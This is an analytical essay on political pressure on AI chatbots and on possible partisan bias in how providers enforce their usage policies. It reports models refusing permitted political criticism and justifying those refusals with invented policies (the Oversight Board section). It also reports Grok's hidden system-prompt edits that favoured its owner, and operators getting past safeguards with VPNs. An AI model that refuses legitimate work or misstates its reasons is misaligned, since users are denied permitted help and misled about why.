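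The demand to remove X from the app stores was about unlawful harm. A 2025 US law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and regulators with no stake in American elections objected to the same pictures. A week later, eight senators put questions about such images to several large platforms, not only to X (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff Joins Sen. Blunt Rochester, Colleagues*, 2026), which weakens any suspicion among Musk's defenders that Democrats were going after a political enemy. A better objection is that the remedy was far wider than the harm. The problem was an image tool, but removing X would have cut new users off from a network where millions of people argue about politics.

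### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

In October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about a false allegation generated by Gemma, a family of small Google models that developers can download and build into their own products. According to Blackburn (2025), when Gemma was asked whether she had been accused of rape, it answered that a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign, and it linked to news articles that did not exist. Her grievance was real, since there was no such accusation and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma had also generated false child rape allegations against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck.

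Blackburn raised the Starbuck case at a Senate hearing on how federal officials had "jawboned" technology companies into silencing Americans. When a Google vice-president replied that language models sometimes hallucinate, or make things up, she told him to shut Gemma down until Google could control it. In a letter the next day, she repeated the demand, set a deadline for a written explanation, and asked what Google had done to remove political bias from its models.

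Within days Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try the model, but let developers keep their access. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been using a developers' tool to ask factual questions. Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied. In her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she noted that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of other products. She now told Google to shut its AI models down "completely" until it could control them.

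Inventing a crime about a named person can be defamation, so the core of her complaint concerned unlawful harm, and anyone in her position could have made it. She also alleged bias, citing two conservatives whom Gemma had defamed. Showing bias would have required asking the same question about senators of both parties, which is easy to do. She reported that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not invent anything when asked about her, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented the false story. It is decent evidence of that, but it also weakens the charge of bias, because a company that wanted to smear conservatives would be unlikely to exclude its most widely used model.

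Courts would probably treat her letters as persuasion, as they did Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amazon. Mchangama, who directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, nevertheless counts the episode among government attempts to censor chatbots. Gemma in AI Studio was a free tool for developers, so Google gave up little, which may explain why it acted so fast.

### The Missouri letters

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to one prompt: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* complains that four chatbots gave misleading answers, but says that only three, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, ranked Trump last. Bailey considered the ranking false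 because Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states.

Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, which lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices. He reasoned that a company deceives its customers if it advertises a neutral chatbot but trains a slanted one. He demanded internal records on how the companies select or suppress material. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that the wording of this demand could cover nearly every document about training a model. Bailey also suggested that the companies could lose their immunity under Section 230. *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* (Brown, 2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, replies that the statute protects companies that host other people's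 words, whether or not they advertise their own as neutral. If a chatbot's answers are the company's own words, Section 230 may never have covered them, so the companies would have little immunity to lose.

The consumer-protection theory would make sense if a company secretly instructed its model to disparage one party while selling it as impartial, because customers could fairly say the company had misled them. But Bailey had no evidence of such an instruction, and which president has done best on antisemitism is a matter of opinion. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how companies' products rank the president. Her reasoning follows the Vullo decision.

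Bailey had been on the other side of that argument when his office led the Murthy lawsuit against Biden administration officials. In his press release, he presented the new letters as a continuation of that lawsuit. He sent no letter to xAI, although Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" that week.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not answer. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, said an official in Bailey's position doesn't need to win in court, because the records may contain embarrassing messages that he can publish. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI two months later. By then, the companies had never had to say publicly whether they would have defended the ranking.

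### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Bailey's letters, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy large language models only if they follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines these principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must give accurate answers and indicate any uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements that users can't see.

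The order could point to a real failure. In early 2024 Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as racially diverse, and Google had to stop it from drawing people until it had fixed the problem. The order also says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and it lets a vendor satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The rule is therefore much milder than the order's title suggests, because a company may keep its editorial judgements if it publishes them.

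The money involved is still large enough to matter. Roose's *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had just won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. An agency that cancels a contract over a breach must also charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

In December, the director of the White House budget office followed with guidance for agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", which had singled out one side's beliefs in a rule about neutrality. Vendors must provide their usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, a list of what the filters block, and the results of tests that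 ask the model matched political questions. The guidance encourages but doesn't require agencies to follow it for national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Agencies have since written the principles into contracts in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has the most demanding clause. By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The vendor must test for bias and correct any the government finds, at its own expense, or risk losing payments, a good performance record or the contract. The vendor must also give advance notice of important changes to its safety policies or content moderation settings, so the department could learn of a new refusal rule, and object to it, before the public does.

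By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, relaxed its written standard for AI models after companies complained, but it kept the power to suspend a model without applying any standard. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" and requires vendors to make only "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The draft had allowed a suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

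The Pentagon told its buyers on 20 October that the White House rules are mandatory, and supplied model contract language that each branch can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Supporters of these rules say that the government is only a customer, that no agency has to pay for a chatbot that lectures its staff, and that a benefits office has good reason to want answers that don't favour a party. Lakier sees an unconstitutional threat to withhold money over speech that officials dislike. Either description can be accurate, depending on what an agency does. An agency that rejects a model for failing a published test is acting as a customer. The claim of coercion becomes strong if the agency suspends a model because the public version embarrassed the president. An open-ended list of "other factors" would make these two decisions hard to tell apart. Companies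 also tend to sell the government a version of the model they sell to everyone else, so a change that pleases a federal buyer may reach the public.

Uneven enforcement would be the clearest sign of a political motive. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that the administration has already been uneven. She points out that agencies kept expanding their use of Grok despite complaints that it had spread conspiracy theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. She also objects that vendors largely evaluate themselves and that existing contracts escape review. Hickok's organisation was among those that complained about Grok, so she is a party to this dispute. But an administration that strictly enforced truth-seeking would at least have answered the complaint.

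OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models' political even-handedness in the autumn after the order. The timing alone doesn't show whether the order prompted them, but such tests are useful to the public either way.

### The same complaint from both parties

On the day Trump signed the order, Senator Markey wrote to the heads of the leading AI companies, urging them to fight it. He argued that the definition of neutrality was vague and that companies would avoid any answer that might upset the administration. This was persuasion, since Markey asked for no change to any chatbot's answers and threatened nothing. He also accused Republicans of ignoring evidence on their own side, citing a reply in which Grok wrote that xAI had tried to train it "to appeal to the right". The reply is poor evidence because a model has no reliable knowledge of how its developers trained it, and Grok could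 have picked up the claim from posts on X.

Republicans say that Biden's officials steered AI companies first. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office, summarises a December 2024 report by a House Judiciary subcommittee, which concluded that the administration was funding AI censorship tools and coercing developers to suppress content. The funding claim is the best documented. *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, also from Hageman's office, describes multi-million-dollar grants from the National Science Foundation to universities and non-profit groups that were building tools to moderate online speech "at scale". A government that pays for such tools may well hope that platforms will use them, and the subcommittee accused the foundation of hiding its role.

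The grants do not show any official telling OpenAI or Google what its chatbot should refuse. Three months after the report, Jim Jordan, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the administration had pressed them to censor their AI products, which suggests that the committee did not yet have direct proof. A better example for Republicans is the set of commitments that Biden's White House obtained from seven leading AI companies in July 2023, which included prioritising research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. The commitments were voluntary, but a firm expecting regulation might not have felt free to decline. Even so, asking for research is much less specific than complaining to Facebook about particular posts, as White House staff did by email.

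In March 2026 Trump called on Congress, in his policy framework for AI, to stop the federal government from coercing AI providers into altering content for partisan reasons. Hageman's bill is meant to let Americans seek redress when federal employees do this. If Congress passed it, a user could try to invoke it against a Republican administration as easily as a Democratic one.

### Grok's instructions and its owner

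A model's answers can also shift towards its owner's views when no official is involved. xAI has changed Grok's system prompt in ways that had this effect. These changes are unusually easy to study because a system prompt is plain text that users can sometimes get the model to repeat.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a theme of Musk's own posts, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to start publishing its prompts. In July, the company itself told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and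 xAI deleted the instruction.

If xAI's account of the first two episodes is true, a single employee could change what millions of people read without anyone else's approval. Both changes also suited the company's owner. An employee who knows the owner's views can act on them without being ordered to, just as Facebook's staff guessed in 2021 what the White House would want.

Musk has every right to build a chatbot that reflects his opinions, and users who dislike it can go elsewhere. xAI was at fault for presenting Grok as a truth-seeker while hidden instructions shielded Musk from criticism in February and promoted a theme of his posts in May. His control over Grok is also far from complete, because a few lines in a prompt are a crude way to change a model trained on an enormous amount of text. Roose found that some of Grok's answers stated that humans cause climate change and that the right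 commits more political violence than the left.

### Pressure outside the United States

Officials in other countries can often invoke laws that American officials lack. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described his policies that way. India's deputy technology minister said the answer broke the country's internet rules and criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. A week later the ministry advised companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models in India, then dropped that requirement after an outcry. In March Google began blocking Gemini's answers to many questions about the Indian election. The company had announced similar limits for elections around the world in December 2023, so pressure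 from India was at most part of the reason.

The Indian demand was about viewpoint. A Turkish case in July 2025 was less clear-cut by American standards. Grok had answered users with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and the republic's founder, Kemal Atatürk, and an Ankara court blocked access to some of the posts. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so the state could present the order as a ban on unlawful content, but the same insults would be protected speech in the United States. xAI was deleting Grok's antisemitic posts in the same days, so outsiders cannot tell what additional effect the Turkish order had.

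Mchangama describes a warning that the Dutch data protection authority issued in October 2025, shortly before a national election. The authority said chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral were "unreliable and clearly biased" as voting advisers because they steered people towards parties on the far left and far right. Mchangama counts this as pressure on speech, and criticism from a regulator that can impose fines does carry more weight than criticism from a newspaper. But the authority objected to bias towards both extremes and addressed how well the chatbots did a particular job, so its warning was milder than Bailey's complaint about one president and closer to a product warning.

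### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

A government that punishes criticism at home might also affect what a model will write for people abroad. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). Its staff asked each of ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. They sent the requests from Australia through Google's and Microsoft's business services, which ran mostly on computers in the United States. Neither country has laws against insulting a foreign ruler.

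The Board sorted countries using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it.

Some refusals gave no reason. Claude Opus 4 answered one request with a list of concerns, including that the material could put people at risk or inflame tension. Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not produce content that criticised the King of Thailand or violated the country's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders when the subject was Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. As far as the Board could tell, these policies did not exist, and the same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles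 III without mentioning them.

A user who reads such a refusal will reasonably assume that the company has a rule. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused. This applies to Gemini's remark about Thai law as much as to the invented policies, so the remark doesn't show that Thailand asked Google for anything.

The Board also asked the models for opinions, such as whether people should support or protest against a government. It found no significant difference in how often they refused. But when they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting under restrictive ones. They usually justified advice against protesting by citing the danger to protesters, and seldom by expressing approval of the government.

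This pattern could have arisen without pressure from anyone. Developers train models to avoid putting users in danger, and handing out a flyer against the Saudi crown prince in Riyadh is far more dangerous than handing out one against Trump in Chicago. A cautious model might refuse to write the first flyer even for a user in Australia who risks nothing. Text from countries that censor their press may also contain less criticism for a model to learn from. Or a company may have added a restriction to keep its access to a market. The Board lists biased training data, the interaction of different training methods and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, and says its test can't separate them. The test used a small number of prompts, and because companies replace their models often, the percentages apply only to the models available at the time.

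The test shows that the models treated matched requests differently. To find out whether governments caused the difference, a researcher would have to compare equally repressive countries that had and had not sent the company demands, or run the same prompts on versions of a model from before and after a demand. Both methods require knowing which governments have made demands, and only the companies know that.

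## Enforcement against political uses and influence operations

Outsiders can test a model's refusals with matched prompts, but they can't rerun a decision to ban a particular customer. Political bias could therefore be hardest to detect in enforcement of the rules on campaigning, impersonation, covert persuasion and the tracking of opponents, because the people who break these rules are usually acting for one political side.

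### The rules on political use

OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled" messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. For example, a volunteer for a mayoral candidate may not use ChatGPT to write 40 versions of a fundraising email, each aimed at a different group of voters, even if she reads every email before sending it. She may use it for help with the candidate's speech, because a person will deliver it, and with budgets, briefings and summaries of polls. OpenAI does not say how many messages count as scaled, so its staff have to decide whether five emails do.

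OpenAI has held roughly this position since 2023, when its policy banned high volumes of campaign material and material aimed at particular demographic groups. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the company won't run political advertisements in this election cycle.

Until September 2025, Anthropic forbade users to promote any candidate, party, issue or position, or to lobby officials. It dropped that ban after users complained that it blocked policy research and ordinary political writing. The current policy instead forbids fake personas, hidden sponsorship, content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, and attempts to trick or frighten people out of voting. Under this policy, a volunteer could generate 40 campaign emails if they were accurate and identified their real sender. Google's policy has no rule against campaigning as such, but it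 forbids impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when the user intends to deceive.

These rules can produce bias in different ways. OpenAI's staff can enforce a limit on volume without judging whether a message is true, but the limit probably hurts a poor challenger more than an incumbent with a large staff, even if OpenAI applies it evenly. Anthropic's staff have to judge truth because its policy also bans "false or misleading information" about candidates, parties and policies. If an email warns that a rival's budget will close hospitals, one reviewer may see a fair prediction and another a lie.

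Campaigns also study their opponents, and the rules on profiling are vague about how far they may go. Anthropic bans compiling dossiers on people to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. A campaign's file on a senator's votes and donors is meant to harm the senator's chances, but this is presumably not the kind of harm Anthropic means. OpenAI bans unauthorised profiling that involves private or sensitive information but lets campaigns summarise public records, and much opposition research falls somewhere between the two.

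Anthropic tests its models on 600 election requests, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%, or all but one. These are good results, but one mistake is too few to compare error rates between parties. Under the threshold model described earlier, political pressure changes decisions about doubtful cases first, and the test contains few of these because its requests have clear right answers.

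### Where enforcement can tilt

Investigators tend to find the kind of offender they are looking for. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes part of the company's mission as disrupting abuse by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". Investigators with that goal have useful clues, because foreign operators write prompts in Russian or Chinese and work Moscow or Beijing office hours. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so Russian operators connect through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign in which they also told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written the text. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes some operators asking ChatGPT to help them report to their superiors.

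A consultant in Ohio running 200 fake accounts would give investigators none of these clues. She would write in English, work American hours and pay with a company card, and her prompts would look like ordinary marketing work. OpenAI's methods would probably catch a smaller share of operators like her than of Russian ones, even if nobody at the company intended this.

Investigators can't identify influence operations by judging the text alone. The same comment praising a president may be a supporter's harmless opinion or part of a campaign that a ministry secretly pays for. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said that it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. To enforce a rule against hidden sponsorship, staff have to ask who the user is. This is fair if they are checking whether the user is hiding a sponsor, but enforcement becomes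 selective if it depends on which side the sponsor is on.

Outside tips also influence which operations companies investigate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains how the company found nine influence operations. It found seven through its own work, one through a lead from OpenAI, and one through a lead from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group and so will mostly report on that group. OpenAI says Meta gave it the leads for a Russian operation in Africa (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026) and a Chinese one that posted on both sides of American disputes (*Operation "Uncle Spam"*, 2025). No company publishes the tips it ignored, so a company could act on one party's complaints and ignore the other's without outsiders knowing.

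Companies announce only a tiny share of their bans. Anthropic closes millions of accounts a year and chose the cases it published because they were notable or new. A company could ban both parties' operators fairly and still embarrass only one party through its choice of which bans to publish.

A company can also benefit from its choice of which bans to announce. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had joined American arguments about data centres, tariffs and technology. Some posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The report caused concern in Washington, according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*. The bans look justified, but OpenAI needs new data centres, and the announcement made it easier to dismiss Americans who oppose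 them as dupes of China.

Providers decide separately whether to name offenders. Anthropic named LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm in Istanbul. OpenAI named Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, in its June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. In February 2025, Microsoft exposed a network that had bypassed the safeguards on its AI services to make sexual images of celebrities. It named four members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, but withheld the names of two in Illinois and Florida to avoid disturbing possible criminal investigations. This was a good reason, but it meant that Microsoft named only members outside the United States.

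Companies also decide which operators to report to authorities. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but doesn't list which authorities it told about which case. If an operator worked for the government that would normally receive the report, the company would have no obvious place to send it.

### Who appears in the threat reports

The table shows how many influence operations appear in six rounds of OpenAI reports, from June 2025 to October 2026, and in Anthropic's report of September 2026. OpenAI's cases include a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company (OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025)) and a Chinese one concerned with the South China Sea and Hong Kong (OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025)). Antoniuk (2026) describes the latest two in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. In one,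 Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for.

| Origin of the operation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| China | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Iran | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| US allies and partners (Philippines, France, Turkey, United Arab Emirates) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Kenya, Bangladesh, Iranian exiles, several countries at once | 1 | 3 | 4 |
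| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 26 |

Russia, China and Iran account for 18 of the 26 operations in the table, and the companies attributed none to an American agency, party or firm. The counts are not uniform. Anthropic counted four accounts at Russian state media as one operation and three Iranian institutions as another. The table includes no Chinese influence operations from Anthropic because the company reported its Chinese cases, at least four of them, in the surveillance category.

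The reported operators include some from US allies and partners, and some of these worked for people in power. Comm&Sense used ChatGPT to write comments praising the Philippine president, Bongbong Marcos. The Turkish firm sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections with about a thousand fake accounts, and Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views for Malaysia's sitting prime minister. Anthropic traced another operation "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close US partner. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, impersonated a Swiss organisation to publish human-rights reports, wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN, and compiled files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament.

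Anthropic also banned people it linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled group that wants to overthrow Iran's government and has prominent supporters in Washington. The banned users had made an AI agent impersonate a real activist in live conversations with the activist's contacts. A company that only wanted to please the US government would probably have left out both this case and the Emirati one.

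Google and Microsoft have published less about individual influence operations on their own models, and their searches left out American campaigns. Google's January 2025 study of how hostile groups used Gemini concentrated on Iran, China, North Korea and Russia, and found that Iranian groups did about three-quarters of the influence work. Microsoft reported that in July 2025 it found more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content.

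### Why the count for the United States is zero

Russia, China and Iran may simply run more covert influence operations. In OpenAI's main Chinese case of February 2026, the user described an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. American campaigns can buy advertisements openly, so they have less need for disguise.

Facebook's record gives a rough idea of how many American operations to expect. It removed about 150 deceptive networks between 2017 and 2020, and nine of them, or 6%, came from the United States. If 6% of the operations on AI services were also American, 26 published cases would include none about one time in five, so finding none is mildly surprising at most. The comparison isn't exact, since Facebook's figures are older and its investigators had blind spots too.

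AI providers also have fewer outside sources of leads. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda. The closures should have reduced tips about Russia, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept exposing Russian operations. Leads about Americans probably became scarcer too. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, had studied domestic as well as foreign campaigns, and it lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas.

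Legal and political risk would also discourage a company from naming Americans. A consulting firm in Virginia can sue OpenAI for defamation, which a Russian propagandist is unlikely to do. Legal risk can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic named a French agency that could sue too. The political risk is probably greater. A company that exposed a firm working for either party would have to answer to that party's legislators, and House Republicans had already asked technology companies for records about alleged censorship by AI. Facebook took that risk in October 2020, a month before a presidential election, when it banned Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that had run fake accounts on behalf of the pro-Trump group Turning Point Action. No AI company has publicly done anything similar.

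The remaining possibility is that companies don't want to expose their own government. The best evidence on that comes from social media.

### The pro-American accounts of 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping networks of fake accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The operators invented people and news outlets and attacked Russia, China and Iran, much as foreign governments' operators do when they target the United States. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta listed the United States.

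Both companies gave data to the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published *Unheard Voice* that August. The researchers called the network the most extensive covert pro-Western operation that open-source analysts had examined. It had run for almost five years but reached few people. Most posts drew no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers. In November 2022 Meta linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military.

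Two American companies exposed an American operation, and Meta named the military. But the *Washington Post* reported that a Facebook executive had privately warned the Pentagon about its fake accounts in 2020, two years before the public removal. He argued that if Facebook could find them, America's adversaries could too. There is no sign that Russian operators received a similar private warning.

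The Intercept reported in December 2022, based on internal Twitter messages, that US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts in July 2017. Twitter gave them a label that exempted them from its spam and abuse filters. The military disclosed its ties to the accounts at first but later hid its ties to some of them. Twitter's executives knew by 2020 that the military was running covert accounts, but many stayed up for another two years.

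A label like the one that protected these accounts would work the same way at an AI company. If a filter ignores an account, investigators receive no alert, open no case and have nothing to publish. An exception to a usage policy could have the same effect if staff extended the permission to uses it didn't cover. When Anthropic introduced its exceptions for government agencies, it said its ban on disinformation campaigns would still apply to them. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic enforces that ban.

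The 2022 case makes it realistic, though not proven, that AI companies are reluctant to expose American covert operations. The United States runs such operations, and a company that finds one may prefer to warn the government privately. The reports by OpenAI and Anthropic would look the same whether American agencies don't use their models for covert operations, use them undetected, or were warned privately.

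### Bans by country and ownership

Some enforcement openly follows a government's foreign policy. OpenAI has blocked its developer service in China since July 2024. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and in September 2025 it extended the exclusion to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by owners based in unsupported countries. A majority Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore lost access to Claude, while a Singaporean-owned competitor could keep using it for the same work.

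Anthropic justified the rule on security grounds. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad could pass on what it learned from Claude or use it to train a competing model. The company also had a commercial interest in slowing Chinese rivals, but an executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

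The US government had not asked for a rule this broad in any published order. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies, but in November 2025 it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce. Anthropic's rule covers Chinese-controlled companies whether or not they are blacklisted, and Anthropic announced no similar pause. The company seems to have acted on its own view of China, which it had long urged the government to adopt.

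The rule is public, and Anthropic can apply it identically to every Chinese-owned company. But it treats customers differently because of who owns them, so defending it depends on whether ownership is a good guide to risk. Anthropic's report gives evidence on both sides. It describes Chinese security offices using Claude to pick out citizens for coercive questioning and collect details of a protest march in Vancouver. It also shows that such users get around the block with VPNs, as the Iranian propaganda offices did with foreign phone numbers. A dissident in Tehran has to break the same rule to use Claude, and can lose the account just for that.

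The Emirati case shows that the rule depends on more than conduct. Anthropic concluded that Emirati officials had directed a covert operation against critics, and it banned the accounts involved without restricting Emirati companies in general. The reasons for treating China differently include the larger number of Chinese cases and US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and they are largely matters of foreign policy.

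### No documented partisan ban

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an AI provider banned or spared a user because of the user's party. The best-known ban of an American political user came in January 2024, when OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. Phillips's supporters had paid for the bot, and OpenAI suspended the developer after the *Washington Post* reported on the group behind it.

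OpenAI's rules forbade both campaigning and impersonation without consent, so the ban over Dean.Bot was easy to justify. It is less clear whether OpenAI enforced its rules consistently. Five months earlier, the *Post* had found that ChatGPT would still write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, which the rules also forbade. OpenAI may have acted against Dean.Bot because a newspaper had noticed it. If so, enforcement would tend to fall on presidential campaigns more than on campaigns for county office, which newspapers cover less.

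The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that partisan bans don't happen. To document one, a banned consultant would have to learn that a rival had done the same thing and kept the account. Rivals don't tell each other how they use ChatGPT, and the one who kept the account has no reason to complain. The public learned about Facebook's erased strikes because an engineer collected them and colleagues talked to reporters, and about the military's protected accounts because Twitter changed owners. No AI company has had a comparable leak about its bans.

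Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a provider has made partisan bans, and a 5% chance that outsiders would have heard about them by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the 30% only to about 29%. If outsiders had a 50% chance of hearing, hearing nothing would lower it to about 18%.

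## When the government is the customer

The dispute between Anthropic and the US government left a long public record, whereas there is almost none when an ordinary user loses an account. The dispute led to two lawsuits, and the government had to file its memos and emails in court.

An agency that buys a model can press a provider harder than a regulator can. A regulator needs a statute to impose a rule, and threatening a company in order to suppress speech is coercion. A buyer can ask for an exception to the usage policy as a term of sale and go elsewhere if the provider refuses. Courts give government buyers wide discretion. Even when a contractor shows that an agency dropped it over something it said, judges weigh the contractor's speech against the agency's interest in running its operations well. The agency can also require its contractors to impose the same terms on their own suppliers,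 who took no part in the negotiation. The "woke AI" order already used purchasing terms to influence what models write.

An "any lawful use" clause is the widest exception an agency can ask for. It lets the agency use the model for anything the law allows, whatever the provider's usage policy says.

### The charge of political enforcement

*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, September 2025) reported that Anthropic had refused to grant contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's rules also limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could do with its models. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they worried that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively based on politics, and using vague terms so that it could interpret its rules broadly. Anthropic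 declined to comment.

The complaint about vagueness was fair. Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" for police work, so a contractor could not tell in advance whether, say, matching licence plates against a list of suspects would count. A vague rule makes selective enforcement easier, but this one would have been just as vague for a Democratic administration's contractors, so its vagueness doesn't show that Anthropic favoured anyone.

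Albergotti notes that Anthropic's position had long been in effect, so the company did not invent it to frustrate this administration. This weighs against the charge, but Anthropic could still have applied the old rule more strictly to new officials. It had rewritten the law-enforcement section of its usage policy only a month earlier, and outsiders had to take its word that nothing had changed in practice.

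Anthropic let some intelligence agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence while refusing police contractors. The exceptions covered foreign targets and the refusals concerned Americans, so the difference was in the use rather than in the party it served. Anthropic also gave both answers to the same administration. If it had wanted to obstruct Trump's government, withholding Claude from the intelligence agencies would have had more effect, because in some cases they had no other top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. This doesn't rule out the narrower charge that Anthropic's staff objected to particular agencies, such as ICE, because of what those agencies were doing under Trump.

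Other providers worded their rules differently. OpenAI's policy at the time banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti read as permitting monitoring that the law authorises. The comparison shows that Anthropic had the stricter rule, which its critics may reasonably dislike, but not that it applied the rule unevenly. OpenAI has since tightened its policy, and any law-enforcement use now requires OpenAI's approval.

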